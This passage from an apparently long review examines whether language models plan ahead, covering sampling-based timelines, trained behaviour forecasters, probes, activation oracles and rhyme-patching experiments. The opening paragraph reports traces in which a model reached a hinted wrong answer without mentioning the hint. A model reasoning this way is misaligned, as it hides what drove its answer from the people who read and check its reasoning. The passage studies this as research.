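In another experiment, Macar and colleagues separated the influence of the prompt from that of the text already written. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 traces that ended with the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had evidently shaped many small choices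 that kept pushing the model towards the hinted answer after the hint was gone, so it would be wrong to explain such a trace by a single decisive step.

### Scoring the steps of an agent

The same sampling can score the actions of a language model in a simulated world. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to do household tasks in ALFWorld and elementary science tasks in ScienceWorld, both text environments. After each step, they sampled complete futures and averaged the final rewards. If four of ten futures succeed and success earns a reward of 1, the step scores 0.4. The score estimates the model's expected reward from that point, much like an undiscounted Q-value.

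A score of 0.4 could be good or bad depending on the task, so Kaur and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of known ones. Suppose there are 99 known successful steps, and only 4 score no higher than the new one. Its p-value for success is then (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. This is below their threshold of 0.1, so the step doesn't resemble a success. They calculated a similar p-value for failure and labelled a step only when it resembled just one of the two groups. If the new steps come from the same distribution as the known ones, at most 10% of the steps in each group get the wrong label.

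They then trained probes to predict these labels from the agent's hidden states at steps 2 to 10. In the four layers they report, accuracy was 83–100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50–100% on unfamiliar ones and 60–95% in ALFWorld. These ranges probably overstate how well the probes work, because the labelling leaves out ambiguous steps. On unfamiliar tasks at step 10, one layer scored 50% and the others 100%, which suggests very few labelled cases remained. The guarantee about labelling errors doesn't cover unfamiliar tasks, because they come from a different distribution.

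Kaur and colleagues describe their sampled scores as better aligned with how agents internally plan, but their experiments don't show this. A step can score highly because the agent usually recovers from it, and a probe can learn to recognise a favourable situation without the agent representing any future action. They also made no comparison with a predictor that saw only the text. In a preliminary test, adding a vector pointing towards "success" to the hidden states at step 3 raised accuracy by 1.1%. This hints that the agent uses something related to success, but not that it uses a plan.

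### Training a forecaster

Sampling is too slow for someone who needs a forecast for every query. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) do most of the work in advance. They run a model many times to collect examples of its behaviour, then train a second model to predict that behaviour from a single trace. The second model can do this by learning which patterns in the tokens go with which behaviour, without interpreting the trace as English.

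The forecaster sees a prompt, the complete reasoning trace and the final answer. It predicts one of two things:

- **Rerun consistency** is the probability that another run on the same prompt will give the same answer. If 9 of 10 runs answer 39, the label for each of those nine is 8/9, the share of the other runs that agree with it.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much removing part of the prompt reduces the chance of the answer. If 39 appears in 90% of runs with the full prompt and 45% without one sentence, the label for that sentence is (0.90 − 0.45)/0.90, or 0.5.

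Each forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it will predict, with a small prediction network added, and training updates both. To predict counterfactual sensitivity, Levy and colleagues repeat the prompt after the answer. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the repetition lets the forecaster use the whole trace when it scores each part of the prompt.

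They tested the method on fact checking, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems with OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. They left out the word problems for Qwen because its traces on them were too long. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to read the same traces and make the same predictions. They also tried simple signals from the original model, such as the probability it gave to its final answer. The table shows Spearman correlations, which are 1 when a method ranks every case correctly and about 0 for random guesses.

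| Method | Sensitivity, OLMo | Consistency, OLMo | Sensitivity, Qwen | Consistency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Simple signal | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.016 | 0.206 |

The forecaster had the best average in every column and used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute, but its advantage varied by task. For OLMo's consistency, most of the advantage came from the logic puzzles. Claude was slightly ahead on fact checking, and the forecaster scored only 0.140 on word problems.

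Correlations also don't test calibration. Suppose three events have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a forecaster gives them 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Its Spearman and Pearson correlations, both of which Levy and colleagues report, are 1, but a person who relied on its probabilities would be badly misled about the first and third events.

The forecaster takes little compute to run, but that also excludes the compute used to produce its labels. The test prompts for counterfactual sensitivity average 58 labelled parts, and labelling each part takes ten runs with that part removed. If the other prompts are similar, the whole dataset took more than 3 million runs. Doing that many runs makes sense only if many people will use the forecaster on similar prompts.

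It is less clear how far trained forecasters generalise. Without further training, a forecaster trained on other kinds of fact checking did better on numerical claims than both large models. But when Levy and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on the third, the correlations for consistency were 0.242, 0.005 and 0.118. Up to about 600 steps of further training raised them to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. Counterfactual sensitivity transferred better, with correlations that rose from 0.368–0.650 to 0.641–0.846 after further training. Levy and colleagues say that performance on substantially different tasks remains untested.

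They conclude that the reasoning tokens carry information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for consistency, where removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. They describe the loss as substantial on both tasks, but for sensitivity the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and answer evidently provided almost all the information the forecaster used.

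Neither task involves predicting what comes next in an unfinished trace. The same approach could do this by stopping traces partway, sampling continuations and training a forecaster on timelines like the one for the pen problem. Ten continuations of 5,000 tokens from each of 5,000 prefixes would take 250 million tokens, only two and a half times as many as analysing one long trace at every sentence. Ten samples per prefix give a rough label, but training can average out much of the noise across prefixes.

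### What sampling can't reveal

Sampling is the standard for judging the predictions in a temporal explanation. In the pen example, 78 of 100 continuations first subtracted in the second sentence, so an explanation that put the chance at 95% would almost certainly be wrong, regardless of which hidden states it was based on.

But a model that plans its subtraction and one that doesn't could assign the same probabilities to every text. They would then have the same timelines, sentence effects and resilience scores, however many samples someone took.

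Bigelow and colleagues point out that a person who accidentally says "Billy woke up in a hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. But a model that returns to its original course after such a disturbance needn't have had a plan. In the pen problem, the question stays in the prefix, so a model that went off course could read it again and subtract 9 without having planned to.

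## Reading future steps from hidden states

To tell whether a model represents its later steps in advance, researchers need access to its hidden states, because sampling can't show this. They usually start with probes.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

Suppose we want to know whether a model already represents a subtraction when it finishes reading a word problem. We could run it on several thousand problems and save the hidden state at the last token of each question. The model then writes its traces, and we label each hidden state 1 if the trace contains a subtraction and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies every number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

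$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training looks for weights that make the squared errors small, often with a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

A hidden state in GPT-J-6B holds 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on only 100 problems without regularization could fit almost any labels exactly, including random ones. We therefore have to test the probe on problems it wasn't trained on.

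Even a probe that does well on new problems may reveal little about the model. Questions that end with "how many remain?" usually lead to a subtraction, and the hidden state contains information about those words because the model has just read them. The probe can learn to link the words to subtraction by itself. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, warn that probes overestimate what hidden states contain when they learn to do the task themselves, and that their accuracy may mean little without a reasonable baseline. The risk grows with the size of the probe. If the hidden state stores 4, 12 and 9, a network with a few layers might calculate 4 × 12 − 9 = 39, and we would wrongly conclude that the model already had the answer.

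If a text-only predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence of a plan. Keeping the probe small also makes its success easier to interpret, because it limits what the probe can calculate on its own.

### The token after next

Pal and colleagues tested in 2023 how much of the coming text they could recover from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B. A method that used a trained prompt worked better than the linear probes they tried. They took the hidden state at the end of a prefix such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and used it to replace the hidden state at the same layer in a second run of GPT-J. The second run started from an artificial prompt of ten vectors, and they trained only these vectors, so that the second run would continue as the original had.

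At the best layer, near the middle of the model, this method predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. But the test used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The second run also received the tokens in between, so its input already included "New" when it predicted "York". Accuracy also varied with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 95% where confidence exceeded 90% to 26% where it was below 30%. Pal and colleagues therefore showed that a hidden state often contains the rest of a familiar name or phrase, but not that it contains the next line of a calculation.

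### Prepared for later, or useful now

A hidden state at the last layer only has to produce the next token, so it isn't obvious why it should contain anything about later ones. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. Training can encourage this, since an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that prediction used. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to help later.

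In the pen problem, a model that works out "then take away 9" while writing "4 × 12 =" is pre-caching, because it doesn't need the 9 to write "48". A representation of 4 × 12 as the total number of pens would be a breadcrumb if it helped the model write both "48" now and the subtraction later. A probe might predict the subtraction in both cases.

Wu and colleagues distinguished the two by training models *myopically*. They blocked the training signal that runs from later errors to earlier positions, so each position learned only to predict its own next token, though it could still read the hidden states at earlier positions. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

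They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

A small model doesn't need $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, but storing it there lets the model later add up ten stored values instead of calculating ten sines at once. Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time. When it was needed 30% of the time, their scaled error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the hidden states at position $n$. Because $\sin(10x_n)$ has almost no correlation with $x_n$, the probes couldn't have calculated it from $x_n$ themselves, which makes this one of the few probing results that can't be attributed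 to the probe.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without preparing anything for later. To measure how much preparing reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the current prediction, Wu and colleagues trained a second model that used the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower.

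Pre-caching became more important in larger models, and the researchers consider it non-negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Current reasoning models are much larger, so they may pre-cache more. But these experiments used sequences of 64 tokens, so the results can't safely be extended to traces of several thousand. Pre-caching also differs from planning, because a stored sine is a value used to compute a later output, whereas a plan would represent the output itself.

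### The case for long foresight

Several later studies report that hidden states contain information about a whole response before the model has written any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution
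- which animal appears in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
- whether the answer will be correct
- whether the model will agree with true statements and reject false ones.

The experiments used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested properties that the first token couldn't determine. For the instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The other four predictions clearly beat chance. The probes also worked, though less well, on datasets they hadn't been trained on, such as MATH after training on the easier problems in GSM8K. The probes needed few hidden units, about 16 for length and steps and 8 for correctness, so they probably did little calculation of their own.

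Dong and colleagues' criterion for planning, that a probe can make non-trivial predictions about a model's response, is too weak. A prompt that asks for a detailed essay will get a long response, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A small probe could read such facts about the prompt from a hidden state and use them to make predictions on a new dataset, where hard questions are also more likely to get wrong answers. Predictions of the animal in a story are harder to explain this way, since a prompt that doesn't specify the animal contains little information about it. But the models always took the most probable token, so the prompt determined the choice, and a probe could predict a fox from a hidden state that simply reflects how common foxes are in such stories.

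They also found that accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They take this to mean that models outline a response, then write more locally, and finally return to the outline. The probes may be partly responsible for the dip, because they were trained on hidden states from the prompt and may have worked poorly on those from mid-sentence.

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the length of a reasoning trace from the hidden state at the marker where reasoning begins. They used MATH, a dataset of problems with five levels of difficulty. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

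They then averaged the hidden states for each level and subtracted the easiest level's average from the other four. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 (1 means an identical direction), and were longer for harder problems. Adding the average of these vectors to the hidden states made the traces longer, and subtracting it made them shorter, while the final answers stayed about the same length. The vector worked at least partly by changing how likely the model was to write the marker that ends its reasoning.

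Something in that direction clearly affects how long the model reasons, which is more than most probing studies show. But Sheng and colleagues built the direction from easy and hard questions, so it may represent difficulty rather than a planned number of tokens. A student who notices that an exam question is hard will probably spend longer on it without deciding in advance how many lines to write. Even if the direction does represent a planned length, it would tell a reader that the pen problem needs 60 tokens, but not that the model will subtract.

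### What the next paragraph will contain

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on the content of upcoming text. They took hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to recover the next paragraph. One method inserted the hidden states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. The other used a linear map to turn the hidden states into a vector that a separate program can decode into text.

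For comparison, the researchers also had the model write from an empty prompt followed by the first few tokens of the original paragraph. The scores below measure how similar each text is to that paragraph, using a program that converts texts into vectors.

| Source of the text | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states in an empty copy | 0.43 |
| First 5 real tokens | 0.50 |
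| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break therefore carried about as much information as five real tokens. The linear map recovered subjects better than details. A language model acting as judge rated 76% of its texts as being in at least a related field, but only 3% as sharing details with some supporting facts. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they got the general subject right in about half of cases but recovered very little else.

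The prompt gave a title and the topics to cover, so much of the subject was probably available from it, and an empty prompt is an easy baseline to beat. Pochinkov and colleagues caution that a complex enough probe could indicate plans that aren't there, and that a probe's failure doesn't prove there was no plan.

They also used Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics to look at when the next topic appears. Text generated from hidden states shortly before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They call the model relatively myopic. However, the method has a model continue writing from a given hidden state, and a model halfway through a paragraph about blockchain will naturally write more about blockchain, even if it has stored the next topic somewhere. The result at the break fits the breadcrumbs explanation well,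 since the model needs the topic then to choose the next paragraph's first word.

### The case for short foresight

Xu and colleagues designed a probing method, Tele-Lens, to test foresight throughout a reasoning trace and on very different tasks. Tele-Lens passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then usually through the model's output step, which gives a probability for every token. They used it to predict the next eight tokens and the final answer, and used a variant to predict the length of the trace.

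Of the 12 tasks, three are artificial problems that need many explicit steps, five involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge and reading. Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more regular traces, and the researchers treat its foresight as an upper bound.

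One of the artificial tasks, parity, asks whether a chosen digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The model goes through the list and keeps count. Xu and colleagues measured the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer after each of the last digits:

| Position in the trace | Task-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits still to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
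| One digit still to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the running count in the model's trace and the last digit in its prompt were enough to determine the answer, yet the probe still predicted it no better than chance. The cycle task, which asks whether two points in a network are connected, showed the same pattern. The probe could read the answer only once the trace had found a complete path or cycle.

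On easier questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, the probe could often roughly guess the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues argue that these guesses reflect a vague impression rather than a precise plan, because they were less accurate on almost every task than the model's own answers without reasoning. This comparison is only suggestive, since a probe can lose information that the model would have used. The researchers also had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the early guess was very confident. This happened on 16.2% of common-sense questions and never on parity, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

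The probe's prediction of an upcoming token counted as correct if the real token was among its top five predictions. With the 7B model, accuracy passed 50% only for the next two tokens. The probe predicted further ahead on tasks such as parity, where traces follow a fixed pattern, and its accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Samragh and colleagues' system predicted about four tokens ahead in mathematics, but it had the advantage that its placeholders passed through every layer of the model.

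The probe's predictions of trace length were unreliable on most tasks. They were good on parity and one other artificial task, but in both, trace length depends on input length, which the model can see. The probe did badly on the cycle task, where trace length depends on the path between two points.

### How the choice of task explains the difference

These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. The probes that seem to predict distant steps mostly pick up information that can be guessed from the prompt, while the probes that fail are meant to predict information that can only be found by working through the problem.

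| What the probe looks for | Result | What the prompt may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a trace on MATH (Sheng and colleagues) | Correlation above 0.8 | The difficulty of the problem |
| Subject of the next paragraph (Pochinkov and colleagues) | 76% in a related field or closer | A title and a list of topics |
| Answer to a common-sense question (Xu and colleagues) | Rough guess within a few tokens | Associations between the question and an answer |
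| Parity of a list of digits (Xu and colleagues) | Chance until the model has counted every digit | Nothing, unless someone counts |

Some disagreement about length remains, because Xu and colleagues included MATH among their tasks. Differences in the models and probes may explain part of it. Xu and colleagues seem to have trained each probe on all 12 tasks together, whereas Sheng and colleagues trained theirs on MATH alone.

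So before a model writes anything, its hidden states probably give a good indication of the type of problem, its difficulty, and the answer if it is easy to guess. They don't seem to contain the results of steps the model hasn't taken. This suggests that latent planning is limited, but parity is a severe test because a single pass through the layers can't do that much counting. Hidden states can represent a method for solving a problem without representing the answer. After the model reads the pen problem, for example, they might represent "multiply, then subtract" but not 39.

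None of these studies tested for such a procedure directly. Dong and colleagues' step counts come close, but a count doesn't identify the steps. Tele-Lens predicted further ahead on parity traces, which could mean that the model represents its counting procedure or that the probe learned to continue a regular pattern. A better test would use similarly worded problems that different methods can solve, and check whether a probe can predict which method the model is about to use. If the probe predicted the method better than a text-only predictor before the trace revealed it, the probe would have found information that a temporal explanation could use.

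### Decoding an agent's next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues tried to read a whole sequence of actions. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a maze and moved towards a goal one square at a time, reasoning before each move. They saved hidden states at three tokens just before the reasoning and again just after it, and trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from these states.

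The decoder could find the way through the maze by itself, so Arghal and colleagues took two precautions. They made the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its own first move to guess the second. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that a decoder that was solving the maze would do better with more layers. The two-layer decoder did best overall.

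It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But for sequences of five or more moves, the hidden states from before the reasoning gave better predictions, with all five moves correct in 7.3% of cases and all seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the broader route to the immediate move.

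The precautions make it less likely that the decoder solved the mazes, but don't rule it out. A four-layer decoder trained on only 3,000 journeys may do worse because it overfits, even if a two-layer decoder is working out part of the route. A decoder that predicts all the moves at once could still work out the route, because every prediction can draw on the same information about where the agent and the goal are.

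The hidden states did contain that information. In the same study, a small nonlinear probe recovered the contents of about 75% of the maze's squares before the reasoning and 60% after it. A decoder that works out routes from a map would also do better on long sequences before the reasoning, when the map is easier to recover. So the reversal that Arghal and colleagues attribute to planning could come from the map alone.

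Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Agents in open mazes often repeat a move, so a predictor given only the rough direction of the goal would get many short sequences right. The agent also reasoned again before every move, so its fifth move wasn't simply the fifth step of its initial plan. The differences on long sequences are small too, since 7.3% of the 300 test journeys is about 22.

Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether the agent uses the information the probes read. They replaced hidden states with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them at a single layer, at the probed tokens, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the map tokens or just before the action. The plan was readable to some extent at the probed positions, but they found no sign that the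 agent used it there.

### Plans that firm up as the model writes

Most of these studies treat the start of a response as the natural place to look for a plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that it may be the worst place. A prompt written by a person differs from the text a model would produce, so at first the model is unsure which continuation fits and relies on its general expectations. They express this with Bayes' rule:

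$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\, P(s)$$

Here $I$ is the text so far, $s$ is a possible complete response, and $P(s)$ is the probability the model assigns to $s$ for this kind of task in general. As the model adds its own text to $I$, the first factor has more influence and the plan becomes stable. An early plan would then predict later tokens badly because the model has since replaced it with a better one.

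In the first experiment, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, starting from 69 different heights. At each comma, a linear probe predicted the third number after it. The share of the variation it explained rose through the list to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues fitted each probe to 69 hidden states, each with about 4,000 values, and describe no test on sequences the probe hadn't seen. The penalty on the weights limits overfitting, but the figures are probably still too high. Overfitting alone doesn't obviously explain why they rise, and repetition is a more likely explanation. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repeating patterns, and once a list has begun to repeat, anyone can predict the third number ahead from the numbers already written. The experiment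 needed a baseline that used only those numbers.

The second experiment measured outputs instead of hidden states. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers drifted towards the right range. When Llama continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself, its first number averaged 9.4. Switching to its own numbers significantly changed Llama's first number in five of the seven conditions, but moved it closer to the true average in only three of them and further away in the other two. For Qwen, the switch made no significant difference in any condition. Even when a model's first number is far off and later ones improve, this doesn't show that the model had planned the later numbers.

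Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether free text behaves the same way. If it does, a temporal explanation of a reasoning trace would have to be updated as the model writes, and an explanation given after the first sentence would be the least reliable. Forking points, where one sampled token changes the likely answer, are a separate reason to expect this.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

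An ordinary probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer any question about them in plain language, so a user could ask "What will the model do next?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that they can answer questions very different from those in their training. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training includes predicting the tokens that come before or after a set of hidden states, which directly trains the oracles to describe future text.

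Activation oracles are also the largest probes used for this purpose, which raises the risk that they work out an answer themselves instead of finding it in the hidden states. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the hidden states and answers from that text. Given hidden states from the pen problem, an oracle could reconstruct the question about giving away 9 of 48 pens, solve it, and report that a subtraction is coming. The report would be correct even if the original model had not represented that step.

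In one kind of test in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle has to describe information that fine-tuning gave to a model and that the text doesn't mention, so reconstructing the text isn't enough. Researchers could test for plans in a similar way by fine-tuning a model to check every result by an unusual method, such as adding the 9 pens back to 39, and asking an oracle about the next steps before the trace gives any hint of the habit. If the oracle named the check, but failed to name it when given the original model's hidden states on the same text, the information must have come from the fine-tuned model's hidden states. It could still be a general effect of the fine-tuning that doesn't influence what the model writes.

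## Changing hidden states to test whether a plan is used

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads from a hidden state, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the text changes too. Rhyming couplets suit this test because the first line determines the sound that must end the second, so researchers know beforehand what a plan would contain and where its effect should appear.

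### Swapping one rhyme for another

Ma and Rui use pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. In one pair, the first line ends in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". *Activation patching* moves a hidden state from one run to the other:

1. Run the model on the "fear" line and save the hidden state at one position and one layer.
2. Run it on the "fright" line, but replace the hidden state at the same position and layer with the saved one.
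3. Let the later layers continue from there, and let the model finish the second line.
4. Repeat this many times and count how many lines rhyme with "fear".

In one such run, the model had read "fright" but finished with "and hoped that someone would appear".

*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Researchers average the hidden states from many lines with rhyme $t$, subtract the average from many lines with rhyme $s$, and add a multiple of the difference while the model works on a new line with rhyme $s$:

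$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}^{(t)} - \bar{h}^{(s)})$$

The strength $\alpha$ is often 1.5. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one line, so the vector mainly contains the differences between the two groups. Patching also copies everything else in the state, so it helps if the two prompts are nearly identical.

An explanation that says "in order to" is supported only if the words before the ending also lead naturally to the new rhyme, as "Someone would" leads to "appear". Earlier words that were merely different wouldn't be evidence of a plan.

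### The first causal evidence

Lindsey and colleagues provided the first evidence of this kind in 2025, from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network, a *transcoder*, to break the model's internal computation into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

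When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending had also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which suits "habit". When the researchers injected features for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "green". In 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

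This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can hold a particular word in advance and write towards it. How often it does so is less clear, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a proprietary model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They add that Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line, which matter in other models.

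### Where the model stores the rhyme

Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. The rhyming word came about 8 tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes that looked 8 tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much more often than such guessing would, and in the largest model of each family they clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

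They then patched the last word and the line break separately, using five pairs of first lines and 20 samples per pair at each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, about where patching the line break started to work. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected 63% of outputs to the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). Ma and Rui conclude that the model moves the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and that later tokens get it from there.

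In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word worked at every layer and patching the line break had almost no effect at any. The difference is just as clear when the researchers replace the hidden states at all layers at once:

| Model | Outputs redirected by patching the last word | Outputs redirected by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
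| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. In the large Qwen and Llama models, the probes therefore detected a rhyme at a position where the model doesn't seem to use it. Many probing results on longer texts haven't been checked this way, and some could fail for the same reason.

Ma and Rui traced the Gemma effect to a few *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that copy information from one position to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the three heads that attend to almost nothing else changed nothing, but replacing those of the top five redirected 46% of the model's outputs. In a stricter test, they ran the "fright" line with only the last word's state swapped and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting only those outputs into an otherwise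 normal run redirected 57% of the model's outputs, about 90% of the full effect. Random sets of heads had no effect.

The 90% figure is a ratio of two rates from the same five pairs of lines, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. The success rate also varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. This variation is much too small to explain the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models, and steering showed the same contrast with far more data.

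However, Ma and Rui counted only line endings. The prompts they list already contain the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they didn't measure whether the words the model added before the ending prepared for the new rhyme. The hidden state at the line break may also contain only a sound to match, not a chosen word like "appear".

### Planning for "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied the words in between, starting with a task where the planned word must affect the word before it. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "an accountant". It can choose "an" reliably only if it has already worked out something about the next word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 458 such descriptions, 77% of which need "a".

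The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two did better as size increased, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. In a second task, a model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always got the verb right. Smaller ones often wrote "there are 1", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. Models of all sizes did poorly on a Spanish version with "el" and "la", getting "la" right at most 60% of the time.

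Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" at the word "is", before the article. Where the model had succeeded, they set such features to zero, which made the correct "an" less likely. Where it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Doing the same to random features didn't help. The changes had almost no effect when the right word was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" unless something makes it write "an".

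A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features directly make "an" more likely because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that specifically promote "an". This meets the researchers' strict standard for latent planning, but the plan covers only the next two words.

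### Rhymes that arrive at the last moment

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less in verse. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they ordinarily rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. The middle of the second line also changed, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models it changed more than random sampling would explain.

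To test whether the altered middle of the line set up the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. When they turned the steering off and gave the model the altered middle, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. They call the evidence for backward planning mostly negative, although the two largest models showed a slight trend toward it.

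Their transcoders suggest how a model can rhyme without preparing for it. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending activate and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme sound. Boosting these features early in the line made the rhyme come more than two words too soon, and some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

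A few lines did contain more specific preparation, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers boosted such features while the model continued children's stories. A sentence about a girl who "saw a cat" then continued with "in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

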